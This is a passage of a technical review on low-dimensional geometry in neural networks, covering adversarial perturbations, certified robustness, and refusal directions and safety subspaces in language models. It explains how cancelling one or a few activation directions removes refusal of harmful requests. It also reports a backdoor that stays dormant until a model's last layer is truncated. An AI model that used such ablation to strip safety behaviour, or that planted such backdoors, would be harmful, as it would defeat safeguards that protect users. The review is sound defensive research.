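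The conditions are harder to apply to real networks because networks with rectified linear units have gradients that jump. Dohmatob and colleagues therefore prove a second version of their result, which requires only that the gradient not vary too much near each input. They show that wide networks with random hidden weights meet this requirement, as do two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values during training. They couldn't extend the proof to fully trained networks, and they leave classifiers with more than two classes to future work.

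In a test on a trained network that tells the digits 0 and 8 apart, the measured fooling rates were never below the bound. But the bound was calculated on the assumption that the gradient doesn't vary at all. The test therefore shows that the linear approximation worked for this small network, but not that the network met the conditions of the theorem.

The earlier preprint, *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), contains a stronger result for universal perturbations. If inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded decision region, a single perturbation about √d times shorter than a typical input can move nearly all of them out of the region. This happens because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface. Real images are not spread uniformly, and the preprint only conjectures that a weaker assumption would be enough.

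### Attacks on adversarially trained models

An adversarially trained network may have learned different features from an ordinary substitute, in which case directions borrowed from the substitute should help less. Lord and colleagues ask when such transfer would fail, but their main experiments used only networks with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues ran HopSkipJump with and without their learned space on three adversarially trained models. The table gives the share of initially correct images that each model still classified correctly after the attack.

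| Adversarially trained model | Budget in the test | Ordinary HopSkipJump | With the learned space |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, birds | Euclidean, 2 | 74% | 24% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Per pixel, 4/255 | 58% | 47% |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet | Per pixel, 4/255 | 76% | 59% |

The dramatic result in the first row probably occurred because this model was never very robust. Liu and colleagues trained it themselves with a Euclidean budget of 5, yet the attack in the learned space needed a median length of only 0.88. The same attack needed 0.82 on their ordinary bird classifier, so the training added almost no protection.

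The two ImageNet models are better evidence, because other groups had trained and released them. Their accuracy fell by 11 and 17 percentage points. Each test used only about 100 images, which gives each accuracy a standard error of four or five points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The attacker again needed only labels, a public network and some images, and didn't have to know how the model was defended.

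The ordinary version of HopSkipJump had overestimated the models' robust accuracy, so these drops don't mean that the learned space made the models weaker. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and an attack with access to the weights might lower that limit further.

In Dohmatob and colleagues' bound, adversarial training can help by increasing the margins or by making the gradients less aligned with the attacker's subspace. If the subspace is random, training can help only by increasing the margins, because α then depends only on k and d. It could in principle do both when the attacker takes directions from ordinary networks. The ImageNet results suggest that these two models still shared enough directions with an ordinary DenseNet for the attacker to benefit.

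## Does refusal in language models rest on a few directions?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with harmful acts. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that in many open models, a single direction in the activations strongly mediates refusal. This direction lies inside the network, and researchers study it by changing the activations, whereas the attacks on image classifiers looked for directions in which a small change to the input causes an error.

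### Changing activations and changing inputs

Someone who has a model's weights can remove every activation's component along a chosen direction as the model runs. The same rule applies to every prompt, with no set limit on how far an activation moves. An adversarial perturbation, however, is limited in size and affects the inner layers only through the network's own computation.

Suppose an activation has length 10 and a component of 6 along the refusal direction. Removing that component moves the activation by 6, more than half its length. If the model then stops refusing, refusal depends on that direction. But this doesn't show that the model is as sensitive as an image classifier, where changing an image by a few per cent of its length, or much less, is enough to change the label.

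An attacker who can only write prompts can produce only the activations that some text causes. Perhaps no prompt has the same effect as cancelling the direction, and a prompt might get around refusal without affecting the direction. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) therefore limits its claims about fragility to direct changes in activations, excluding prompts and further training. Prompt attacks and direct changes to activations may still be related. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) cites work on adversarial training by Yu and colleagues as confirming that removing the refusal feature approximates the worst-case change to a model's safety.

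### One direction or a cone of several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, defined a refusal direction by two properties. Adding more of it must make refusal steadily more likely, and cancelling it must stop the model refusing harmful requests while preserving its behaviour on harmless ones. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has both properties. Each region is a cone,

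λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the bᵢ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Negative coefficients are excluded because they could work against refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

A cone contains infinitely many refusal directions, but the model's decision to refuse may still depend on a single quantity. Suppose a model refuses whenever the components of its activation along b₁ and b₂ add up to more than 1.5, and a harmful request gives each component the value 1. The sum is 2, so the model refuses. Cancelling either b₁ or b₂ lowers the sum to 1, and cancelling any direction between them lowers it to 1 or less, so the model no longer refuses. Every direction in this two-dimensional cone therefore mediates refusal, even though the decision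 depends only on the sum.

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions that carry separate signals. Because later layers are nonlinear, cancelling one direction may change how far the activation extends along another, even if the two are perpendicular. The researchers call directions representationally independent if intervening on one leaves the others unaffected, and they found several refusal directions that meet this stricter condition. In the example, b₁ and b₂ would also meet it. The result is good evidence that refusal uses several signals, but those signals could still feed into one decision.

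The direction found by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless prompts also seems to represent more than refusal. Cancelling it lowered all seven models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The score of the largest Qwen2.5 model tested fell from 70.8 to 63.3. When Wollschläger and colleagues instead cancelled a direction they had optimised to preserve harmless answers, that model's score fell only to 67.9.

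Other studies separate refusal from related behaviour. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for recognising harm and another for refusing. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful after an attack has stopped it from refusing. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) studied both general refusals and those triggered by safety training. In one Llama and one Qwen model, five-dimensional subspaces did not fully capture general refusal. A few directions may therefore be enough to disrupt safety refusals without accounting for everything a model does when it refuses.

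### How concentrated is the change made by alignment?

Alignment is the training that makes a model helpful and safe. To measure what it changed, researchers can run the same prompts through the model before and after alignment. Subtracting the earlier activations from the later ones gives one difference vector per prompt. Nakamura combined these vectors into a matrix and counted the principal directions needed to account for 95% of the sum of its squared entries. A small count means that alignment moved activations mostly along a few directions.

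Researchers usually prompt the aligned model in a chat format, with markers around the user's message, but prompt the original model in plain text, so the difference between the models includes the effect of the format. Nakamura measured three pairs of models on 200 harmful requests, with and without matching the format. The table gives approximate numbers of directions, calculated from the published proportions and averaged over layers.

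| Model | Dimensions | Harmful requests, format not matched | Harmful requests, format matched | Same, after subtracting the average shift | Harmless questions, format matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 46 | 12 | 78 | 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 34 | 17 | 76 | 34 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 34 | 16 | 80 | 18 |

Matching the format reduced the count by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, so earlier measurements of this kind would have made alignment look less concentrated than it is. Nakamura states the reverse at one point in the paper's conclusion, but the tables are clear. Most of the remaining concentration comes from one shift that all the harmful requests share. When Nakamura subtracted this shift, the count rose to between 76 and 80.

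That shared shift is mostly unrelated to safety, because harmless questions produce much of it too. The strongest direction in the matched data had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Subtracting the average shift on harmless questions raised the similarity to 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen. Some of this agreement follows from the definitions. The refusal direction is the aligned model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless prompts. After the subtraction, the average of the matched data is that same difference minus the corresponding difference in the original model.

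Concepts unrelated to safety also often need few directions. In Llama and Gemma, contrasts between English and French and between questions and statements needed about 31 to 37 directions, 1.9 to 2.7 times as many as safety. In Qwen, even the change on ordinary factual questions was nearly as concentrated as the change on harmful requests. Safety is therefore concentrated in a few directions, but only modestly more so than these other concepts. Part of the difference could come from the prompts, since less varied prompts would tend to need fewer directions.

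The size of a direction is also a poor guide to its effect on refusal. In Llama, cancelling the second-largest direction alone had almost no effect. Nearly eliminating refusal required cancelling one leading direction in Gemma, about ten in Qwen and more in Llama. Cancelling the same number of random directions usually changed little.

*SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found similar variety. Harmful and harmless prompts separated along a few directions across 21 models, but the direction that affected refusal varied. In tests on six models, cancelling at least one of the chosen directions detectably reduced refusal in four. Gemma-2-9B was one of the exceptions, although a single direction had been enough in Nakamura's test of it. The two studies intervened differently, so a claim that one direction controls refusal is hard to interpret without a description of the intervention.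 Before any intervention, four of the six models refused fewer than a third of the harmful requests, which left little refusal to remove.

Lee and colleagues also tried to predict which models would stop refusing harmful requests after further training on harmless examples, using a fragility score computed from activations. Among the initially safe models, Gemma had the lowest score and was the only one that still refused some harmful requests after the largest training run. This is weak evidence that the score can predict fragility, because the pattern depends on one model.

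### Is there a safety subspace in the weights?

If safety training changed only a small, separate part of the weights, a developer could protect that part during later training. To assess such a claim, researchers must test whether the changed part is specific to safety. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues that placed safety-critical regions in about 3% of parameters and 2.5% of ranks. Some newer methods rely on a similar idea. For example, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) restricts its safety update to low rank, partly because safety is expected to occupy few dimensions and partly to avoid overfitting.

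Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted the original weights from the aligned weights and took the top singular vectors of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then trained the aligned models further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and measured how much of each new weight change lay in the subspace. The share was about the same for both kinds of training, and no larger than in random subspaces.

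Weight changes inside the candidate subspace had somewhat more effect than changes of the same size elsewhere, but they strengthened useful and harmful learning alike. The advantage was often small. On a five-point harmfulness scale, keeping the part of the harmful update in the top three quarters of directions gave Llama 3.2 1B a score of 3.66, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random choices of directions. For the smallest Qwen model, one random choice scored slightly higher than the top directions.

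Ponkshe and colleagues then mixed 20% harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the resulting update that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell, but accuracy on mathematics also fell, and it fell faster than when they removed random parts of the update. A filter based on this subspace would therefore have removed more useful learning than a random one, without removing harm more selectively.

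They also found that harmful and harmless prompts activate overlapping subspaces. A single direction could still separate the prompts. For example, two groups of activations could vary along the same 50 directions, so that their subspaces overlap completely, but have different averages along one of those directions.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) supports the opposite view. It trained models for safety using low-rank adaptation, which restricts a training update to a chosen small rank. The largest overlap between the update's directions and the model's own main directions was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 after ordinary training of all the weights. The paper attributes the models' losing little general ability to this separation.

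The method imposed the low rank here, so the result can't show that safety training naturally uses few dimensions. An overlap below 0.1 is also not far above chance. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.016, and the largest of several hundred such overlaps would be around 0.05. The results therefore agree with those of Ponkshe and colleagues better than the titles suggest. A developer may be able to add safety in a nearly separate subspace, even though safety in existing aligned models isn't confined to one.

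Zong and colleagues copied parts of two aligned models into matching unaligned ones and tested prompts that only the aligned models had refused. Copying the feed-forward weights restored 4 to 27 of 30 refusals, depending on the model and test, while copying the attention weights restored 0 to 10. But these models have roughly four to seven times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights, so the comparison doesn't show that each feed-forward weight matters more to safety.

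Copying more of the aligned weights sometimes reduced refusal, so the parts interact and their safety contributions can't simply be added up. In one model pair, copying all the feed-forward weights also brought back 11 of 30 refusals of harmless prompts.

### How repeated openings can concentrate refusal

The training method affects the geometry of refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training a model to refuse: imitating answers, imitating answers with explicit reasoning, and learning to prefer one answer to another. In all three models tested, the refusal directions differed between methods. In two of them, training with reasoning also spread the separation between harmful and harmless prompts more gradually through the network. But spreading refusal over more layers doesn't necessarily spread it over more directions within a layer.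 No method distributed refusal while also preserving general ability and leaving behaviour that small edits could correct.

Labunets proposes, more specifically, that refusal is concentrated in a few directions because many refusals in the training data begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets studies OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an open model with one billion parameters and 2,048-dimensional activations.

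A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Suppose the first token of a refusal in the training data is r. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the model's final activation is then

g = −w_r + Σₖ pₖwₖ,

where wₖ is the vector the model uses to score token k, and pₖ is the probability it currently gives that token. If all the refusals begin with the same token, every gradient contains the same term, −w_r. Unless the second term outweighs or cancels it, the gradients point in similar directions.

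To describe the variety of openings, Labunets builds a matrix E with one row per training example and one column per possible token. Each row has a 1 in the column of its first token and zeros elsewhere. The columns are perpendicular, because no example has two first tokens, so the squared singular values are simply the number of times each token appears. They add up to the number of examples N, and the largest is the count of the commonest token. Dividing N by that count gives the stable rank:

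sr(E) = N / (count of the commonest token) = 1 / (share of the commonest token).

The value is 1 if all refusals begin the same way and 4 if four openings are equally common. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the examples, the value is only about 1.4, no matter how the other three divide the rest. Adding a few rare alternatives to a standard apology would therefore barely change the value.

The lemma describes the training targets, and its link to activations is a hypothesis that needs testing. Labunets paired 80 fixed prompts with refusals, varying the number of different refusal openings from one to 16, and did not train the model. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose with the number of openings, though it soon levelled off at the last layer. The stable rank was about 2.3 times as high at an earlier layer as at the last.

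A theorem in the paper bounds how much the stable rank can change between layers if one invertible matrix relates the gradients of all the examples. The stable rank can grow or shrink by a factor of at most the square of that matrix's condition number (the ratio of its largest gain to its smallest). A condition number of 15 would allow up to a 225-fold change in either direction, so the measured factor is much more informative than the bound.

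Labunets also simulated one small training step for each of 60 prompts and compared the resulting changes with the activations that accompany refusal. Both the changes and the activations had stable ranks of around 1 to 3. Their average directions were related as predicted, but their subspaces overlapped only partly. The stable-rank calculation keeps the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, so one shift shared by all the harmful prompts can account for most of the concentration in a few directions, as in Nakamura's data.

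### Training with more varied refusals

To test whether varied openings make refusal harder to remove, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings, each about equally common. (Forty examples can't be divided equally among 16 openings, so the targets' stable rank can't exceed 13.3.) For each version, Labunets took the first checkpoint, or saved stage of training, at which the model refused at least 60% of the questions, then measured how far the refusal rate fell after cancelling one direction.

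Versions with more openings had activation changes of higher stable rank and generally lost less of their refusal. The paper plots the values for these matched checkpoints without listing them. It does give numbers for a comparison over the whole of training:

| Number of openings | Largest fall in refusal rate at any checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 8 | 55 percentage points |
| 16 | 37.5 percentage points |

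If these rates come from the 40 training questions, the falls correspond to 22 and 15 questions, and each has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Taking the largest fall from many checkpoints adds uncertainty. The experiment is stronger evidence for the predicted direction of the effect than for its size.

The fall was also largest around when the model first reached its highest refusal rate, and it shrank with further training. Varied openings might therefore matter less in a model trained for longer. But the released OLMo models remained vulnerable after full training, so the small experiment doesn't reproduce every feature of ordinary safety training.

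There are good reasons to doubt that the result will carry over directly to larger models. Labunets tested one small model family, mostly with supervised training on English prompts, and calculated gradients from the first token alone. Labunets also estimated the direction from the same prompts used to test it, which favours the attacker and leaves open whether the direction would work on new prompts. The study didn't test cancelling several directions at once. If varied openings merely spread refusal over four directions instead of one, an attacker with the weights might be able to cancel all four.

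Even if developers can produce a high rank, it may not protect a model. Nakamura trained small networks to follow an artificial safety rule, with a penalty that spread the resulting activation changes over more directions. Two penalty strengths gave the same effective rank, about 40% of the network's 128 dimensions. After Nakamura cancelled the top 40 directions, the network with the weaker penalty still followed the rule every time, while the one with the stronger penalty followed it 10% of the time. Labunets likewise doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence. A stronger test would use larger models, cancel several directions as well as one, and check whether the models resist adversarial prompts.

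## Does limiting or trimming singular values protect a network?

In Nakamura's small networks, spreading a safety rule over more directions did not reliably protect it. Defences for image classifiers act on singular values more directly. Some cap each layer's largest singular value, some make the singular values more even, and others remove directions. A cap can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain length changes a label, but it lowers accuracy. Evening out the values has made compressed networks harder to fool, though mostly in tests with weak attacks. Removing directions can also lower accuracy, and it can bring out hidden behaviour in a network that someone has tampered with.

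### From a margin to a guaranteed distance

Suppose a network's class scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, with changes measured in Euclidean length. A perturbation of length r then moves the list of scores by at most Lr. Let the margin m be the highest score minus the second highest. The cheapest way to close it is to lower the first score by m/2 and raise the second by m/2, which moves the list of scores by m/√2. The label therefore can't change as long as

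r < m / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. The radius guarantees that the label is stable even if it is wrong, so certified accuracy counts only images that the network classifies correctly and whose radius is at least the budget.

Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of only about 0.07 reduced it to zero, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 103. The other network had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and a certified radius of about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of 0.34. Its certified radius was more than three times the size of the perturbation that eliminated the ResNet's margin, even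 though its own margin was thirty times smaller.

Robustness depends only on the ratio of margin to gain. Dividing every score by 10 also divides the margins and gains by 10, so the labels and the radius stay the same. A defence that reduces gains works only if it reduces margins by a smaller factor.

### Penalties on large gains

In an early defence, *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) trained a classifier in the ordinary way, then continued training with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the whole network's Jacobian, J, at the training images. The difference between two scores changes at a rate of at most √2 times the spectral norm of J, which is never larger than the Frobenius norm. If the boundary near an image is flat, the shortest perturbation that changes the label is therefore at least m/(√2‖J‖_F) long, where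 m is the gap between the two highest scores.

On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm from 0.14 to 0.03 for ordinary digits, and from 0.19 to 0.055 for digits altered by DeepFool. The network also became more robust to DeepFool and two other attacks of the time. But the flat-boundary formula gives an estimate, not a guarantee, because the Jacobian may be much larger a short distance away from the image.

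Penalties on the weights limit the gain everywhere. For each weight matrix W, the Parseval networks that Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017 add the penalty

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F² = (β/2) Σᵢ (σᵢ² − 1)².

This penalty lowers singular values above 1 and raises those below 1. With a suitable step size, each step of gradient descent on the penalty alone replaces σ with σ(3 − σ²)/2, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. In practice, the classification loss also changes the weights, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal, and the Lipschitz constant can exceed 1.

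Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead divides each matrix by an estimate of its largest singular value. It turns diag(1.9, 0.36, 0.36, 0.36) into diag(1, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19). The layer no longer lengthens any perturbation, but one direction still dominates and the stable rank is still about 1.1.

For ordinary networks, bounds on the whole network's gain are usually too loose to certify anything useful. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports bounds of about 52,500 to 196,000 for ResNet18 on ImageNet. Even the smallest bound would give a certified radius of only 0.00013 for a margin of 10.

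### Layers that preserve length

Networks designed for certification often use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every input, so the gain of the stacked matrices doesn't depend on whether one layer's top output direction lines up with the next layer's top input direction. The product of the layers' norms and the true gain of the stack are both 1. Designers also tend to replace rectified linear units with functions that preserve the length of gradients, such as one that sorts values in pairs.

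Perfectly even gains restrict what a layer can do. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that an image filter that acts on one channel and wraps around at the edges preserves all distances only if exactly one of its entries is nonzero, and that entry is 1 or −1. Such a filter can shift an image or reverse its sign, but it can't blur the image or pick out edges. Their network therefore uses plain shifts to combine information from neighbouring positions, and orthogonal matrices to mix channels. Every training update keeps these matrices orthogonal. This took little enough computation to train networks with up to two billion weights.

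A small Lipschitz constant also limits how large the margins can be across a whole dataset. Lai, Huang and colleagues prove a version of this in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and conclude that training shouldn't keep enlarging margins that are already wide. When they reduced the reward for widening such margins, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 36/255 rose from 36.4% to 37.6%.

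### Guaranteed accuracy and accuracy under attack

The table shows the best results of Hu and colleagues. All budgets are Euclidean, and the CIFAR-10 network also trained on artificially generated images.

| Test images | Weights | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
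| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for a larger budget | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Adversarial training gives higher figures on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists one such network with 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a limit on the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best robust accuracy from adversarial training, reached by training on 300 million generated images. The accuracies under attack are upper limits on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower them, whereas certified accuracy is a lower limit.

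The figures of Paiton and colleagues for Euclidean perturbations allow a somewhat closer comparison on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 65.4% accuracy under perturbations of length 0.5, while the network of Hu and colleagues is guaranteed to reach 55.8% at the slightly smaller budget of 0.42. The loss of accuracy in exchange for a guarantee therefore seems moderate on CIFAR-10. It is much larger on ImageNet, where even the network trained for the smaller budget has clean accuracy more than 20 percentage points below that of the adversarially trained one.

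*VanillaBench* found that adversarial training substantially reduced accuracy on clean inputs, even when it compared networks with the same architecture.

Larger networks can have weaker guarantees. In training without generated images, quadrupling the number of weights raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data allowed the larger networks to improve on both measures.

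### Attacks measured in another norm

A Euclidean guarantee gives little protection against attacks that change every pixel slightly. On a CIFAR-10 image, a certified radius of 0.24 covers per-pixel changes of only up to about 1.1/255. On an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, a radius of 1 covers changes of up to about 0.7/255.

A network can resist larger changes than its certificate covers, but its accuracy falls as the changes grow. The network of Lai and colleagues had an accuracy of 81.6% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 68.8% under a per-pixel budget of 2/255 and 21.0% under 8/255. The adversarially trained networks in the *VanillaBench* comparison scored between 27% and 64% under 8/255, but they had the advantage of training against per-pixel attacks.

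A designer can instead certify per-pixel changes directly. The radius is then m/(2L), where L is the Lipschitz constant for changes measured by their largest single value. But orthogonal layers don't keep this constant small. Rotating two values by 45 degrees preserves Euclidean length but turns (1, 1) into (0, √2), which raises the largest value by 41%. Many such layers in a row could make the bound very loose.

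### Errors in the certificates

A certificate can be wrong if its value for L is too low. Spectral normalisation usually estimates the largest singular value with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If each estimate is 5% too low, each layer has a true gain of about 1.05, and 20 layers can have a combined gain of 2.8. The certified radius would then be 2.8 times too large.

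Such errors can make guarantees worthless. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray demonstrated a flawed certifier that certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean budget of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), Tobler and colleagues present a formally verified certifier and use it to certify about 95.4% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, only 0.3 percentage points below the best unverified result. They suspect that simple fully connected networks lack the capacity to be both accurate and certifiably robust on CIFAR-10.

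### Evening out the gains of low-rank layers

Compressed networks need a different kind of control, because low-rank training can leave each layer with a few large singular values. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one, limits how much a layer can magnify a perturbation relative to the signal. For example, diag(2, 0.5) has a condition number of 4. It shrinks the clean input (0, 1) to length 0.5 and stretches the perturbation (0.1, 0) to length 0.2, so the perturbation grows from 10% of the signal to 40%.

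CondLR, a 2023 method by Savostianova and colleagues, fixes the rank of each layer in advance and clamps its singular values to a limited range. The method in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* adjusts the rank during training and uses a penalty instead of a clamp. It writes each weight matrix as USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is a small r-by-r matrix. The nonzero singular values of the whole matrix are then those of S, so the penalty needs to act only on S:

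R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖_F, with α² = ‖S‖_F²/r.

R is zero when all the singular values of S are equal. Unlike the Parseval penalty, R does not require them to equal 1, so it controls how even the gains are but not their size. The condition number κ is provably at most exp(R/(√2σᵣ²)), where σᵣ is the smallest singular value, but this bound quickly becomes loose. For one layer of VGG16 with a condition number of 3.4, the bound would be at least 186.

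The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10 under a one-step attack. The figures for CondLR and plain truncation come from earlier work, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

| Method | Weights removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at budget 0.002 | Accuracy at budget 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0% | 89.8% | 78.6% | 53.7% |
| Plain truncation | 50% | 89.9% | 67.3% | 37.0% |
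| Plain truncation | 80% | 88.0% | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| CondLR | 50% | 90.0% | 72.3% | 50.2% |
| CondLR | 80% | 89.3% | 68.2% | 36.7% |
| Low-rank training, no penalty | 94.6% | 89.6% | 74.7% | 47.6% |
| Low-rank training with penalty | 94.4% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 54.2% |

With the penalty, compression removed more than 94% of the network's weights and left it about as robust to this attack as the uncompressed network. The method did less well on a vision transformer trained on aerial photographs. At the largest Euclidean attack budget, the uncompressed transformer had 89.7% accuracy, while the compressed transformer had 69.9% with the penalty and 62.5% without it.

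One-step attacks are weak, and the paper's other attacks, Jitter and Mixup, do not replace an attack designed for this defence. The experiments also can't show whether the evenness of the singular values itself matters. In the VGG16 layer mentioned above, low-rank training without the penalty raised the condition number from 2.0 to 3.4, but it also raised the largest singular value from 1.9 to 2.8. The penalty could therefore help by reducing the largest singular value, which would agree with the account of Barsbey and colleagues.

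### Directions that a cap leaves out

Limiting the largest singular value sets no minimum for the smallest, but this isn't a problem if the limit covers the whole network, from pixels to class scores. If the network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, no perturbation can move the scores further than its own length, whatever happens along individual directions inside the network.

Capping only the linear layers leaves a gap in protection if the network also contains normalisation or attention. Brau and colleagues note that the gain of layer normalisation grows without limit as an activation's variance approaches zero, and that ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the attack on bottom directions in vision-language models works by adding length that normalisation then divides out, capping the next layer's gain won't stop it.

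Certified transformers have therefore had to give up standard attention or accept weak guarantees. *LipShiFT* (2025) adapts a vision transformer that uses shifts instead of standard attention. On CIFAR-100, it reached 43.3% clean and 34.1% certified accuracy, close to the 49.2% and 35.5% it lists for a convolutional network. For CertViT, an earlier vision transformer, it lists 46.2% clean accuracy but only 9.1% certified accuracy.

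Controlling the condition number doesn't remove null directions either, because it is defined using only the nonzero gains. A layer with 512 inputs and a rank of 64 discards 448 input directions, even if its 64 nonzero gains are all equal.

### Removing directions

Projecting an input onto a chosen subspace removes any part of a perturbation that lies outside that subspace. If P is the projection, the network computes f(Px) and its Jacobian becomes J(Px)P, whose gains cannot exceed the largest gain of J(Px). However, the projection may also shrink the margin, and an attacker who knows the subspace can search within it for a perturbation that works.

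In the model of Melamed and colleagues, the removed directions would carry no class information, so projecting them out would not reduce accuracy. Real defences often choose directions by variance, which is a poor measure of how much a direction helps classification. Suppose that images of two classes vary in brightness with a standard deviation of 10, regardless of class, while a faint texture has the value +1 in one class and −1 in the other. Brightness accounts for 99% of the variance, so the first principal component captures it and misses the texture. A classifier given only this component can do no better than guess. Jetley and colleagues found a similar conflict in trained networks, where the subspaces that contained most of an adversarial perturbation also preserved most of the accuracy.

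Truncating weights raises the same problem. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications*, calculate how it changes the margin when a network's last layer keeps only its top k singular directions. Let z be the activation entering the layer, and let δ be a list with 1 for the leading class, −1 for the runner-up and 0 elsewhere. Truncation lowers the margin between these two classes by

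s = Σ_{i>k} σᵢ (δ·uᵢ)(vᵢ·z).

Discarding a singular direction affects the margin only if the activation has a component along vᵢ and the output direction uᵢ changes the two scores by different amounts. If trimming reduces the margin by more than its original value, the label changes.

For example, suppose a layer that outputs two scores has singular values of 10 and 1. The top direction raises both scores equally, while the second raises one and lowers the other. The second direction accounts for about 1% of the squared Frobenius norm, but it produces the entire difference between the scores. Truncating the layer to rank 1 would leave the scores tied for every image.

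### The smallest weight change that alters a label

Truncation is one of many ways to change weights. Evans and Tanner also derive the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen output. For one input, let z be the activation entering the layer and d the desired change in what the layer computes from it, before any nonlinear unit. The smallest suitable change to the weights is

ΔW = d zᵀ / ‖z‖²,

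which has a Frobenius norm of ‖d‖/‖z‖. In the last layer, closing a margin m requires a d of length m/√2. With a margin of 2 and an activation of length 10, a weight change of size 0.14 is therefore just enough to produce a tie. For earlier layers, one must work backwards through the rest of the network to find d, which gives an exact answer only if the later layers are locally invertible.

Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a small five-layer network. The calculated minimum change was 0.42 in the first layer and about 0.10 in the last two. When they trained one layer's weights at a time to change a label, no successful change was smaller than that layer's minimum.

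A second result covers changes to any number of layers and mirrors the certified radius. A weight change Δθ can alter the label only if

m ≤ √2 · L_θ · ‖Δθ‖,

where L_θ is the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to the weights. Evans and Tanner tested this on a ResNet18 and one CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 2.55. The right-hand side was below the margin when they pruned 10% of the weights and above it at 11%, but the label changed only at 17%. By then the right-hand side was 72.9, nearly 29 times the margin.

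They describe the 10% level as a provable threshold under their assumptions. But they estimated L_θ from the Jacobian at a single setting of the weights, using a form of the power method. The largest gain could be higher at other settings, and the estimate may be too low even at this one, so the experiment supports the theory but doesn't prove that the threshold holds for this network.

### A backdoor that appears after truncation

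Someone who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor that stays dormant at full rank and activates after low-rank truncation. Evans and Tanner demonstrated this by truncating the last layer of several image classifiers. The table gives averages over five repetitions. Trigger success is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model produces the attacker's chosen output.

| Model | Rank, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after | Trigger success, before → after |
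|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 → 8 | 85.9% → 85.1% | 10.1% → 96.2% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 10 → 8 | 93.7% → 93.3% | 10.0% → 98.4% |
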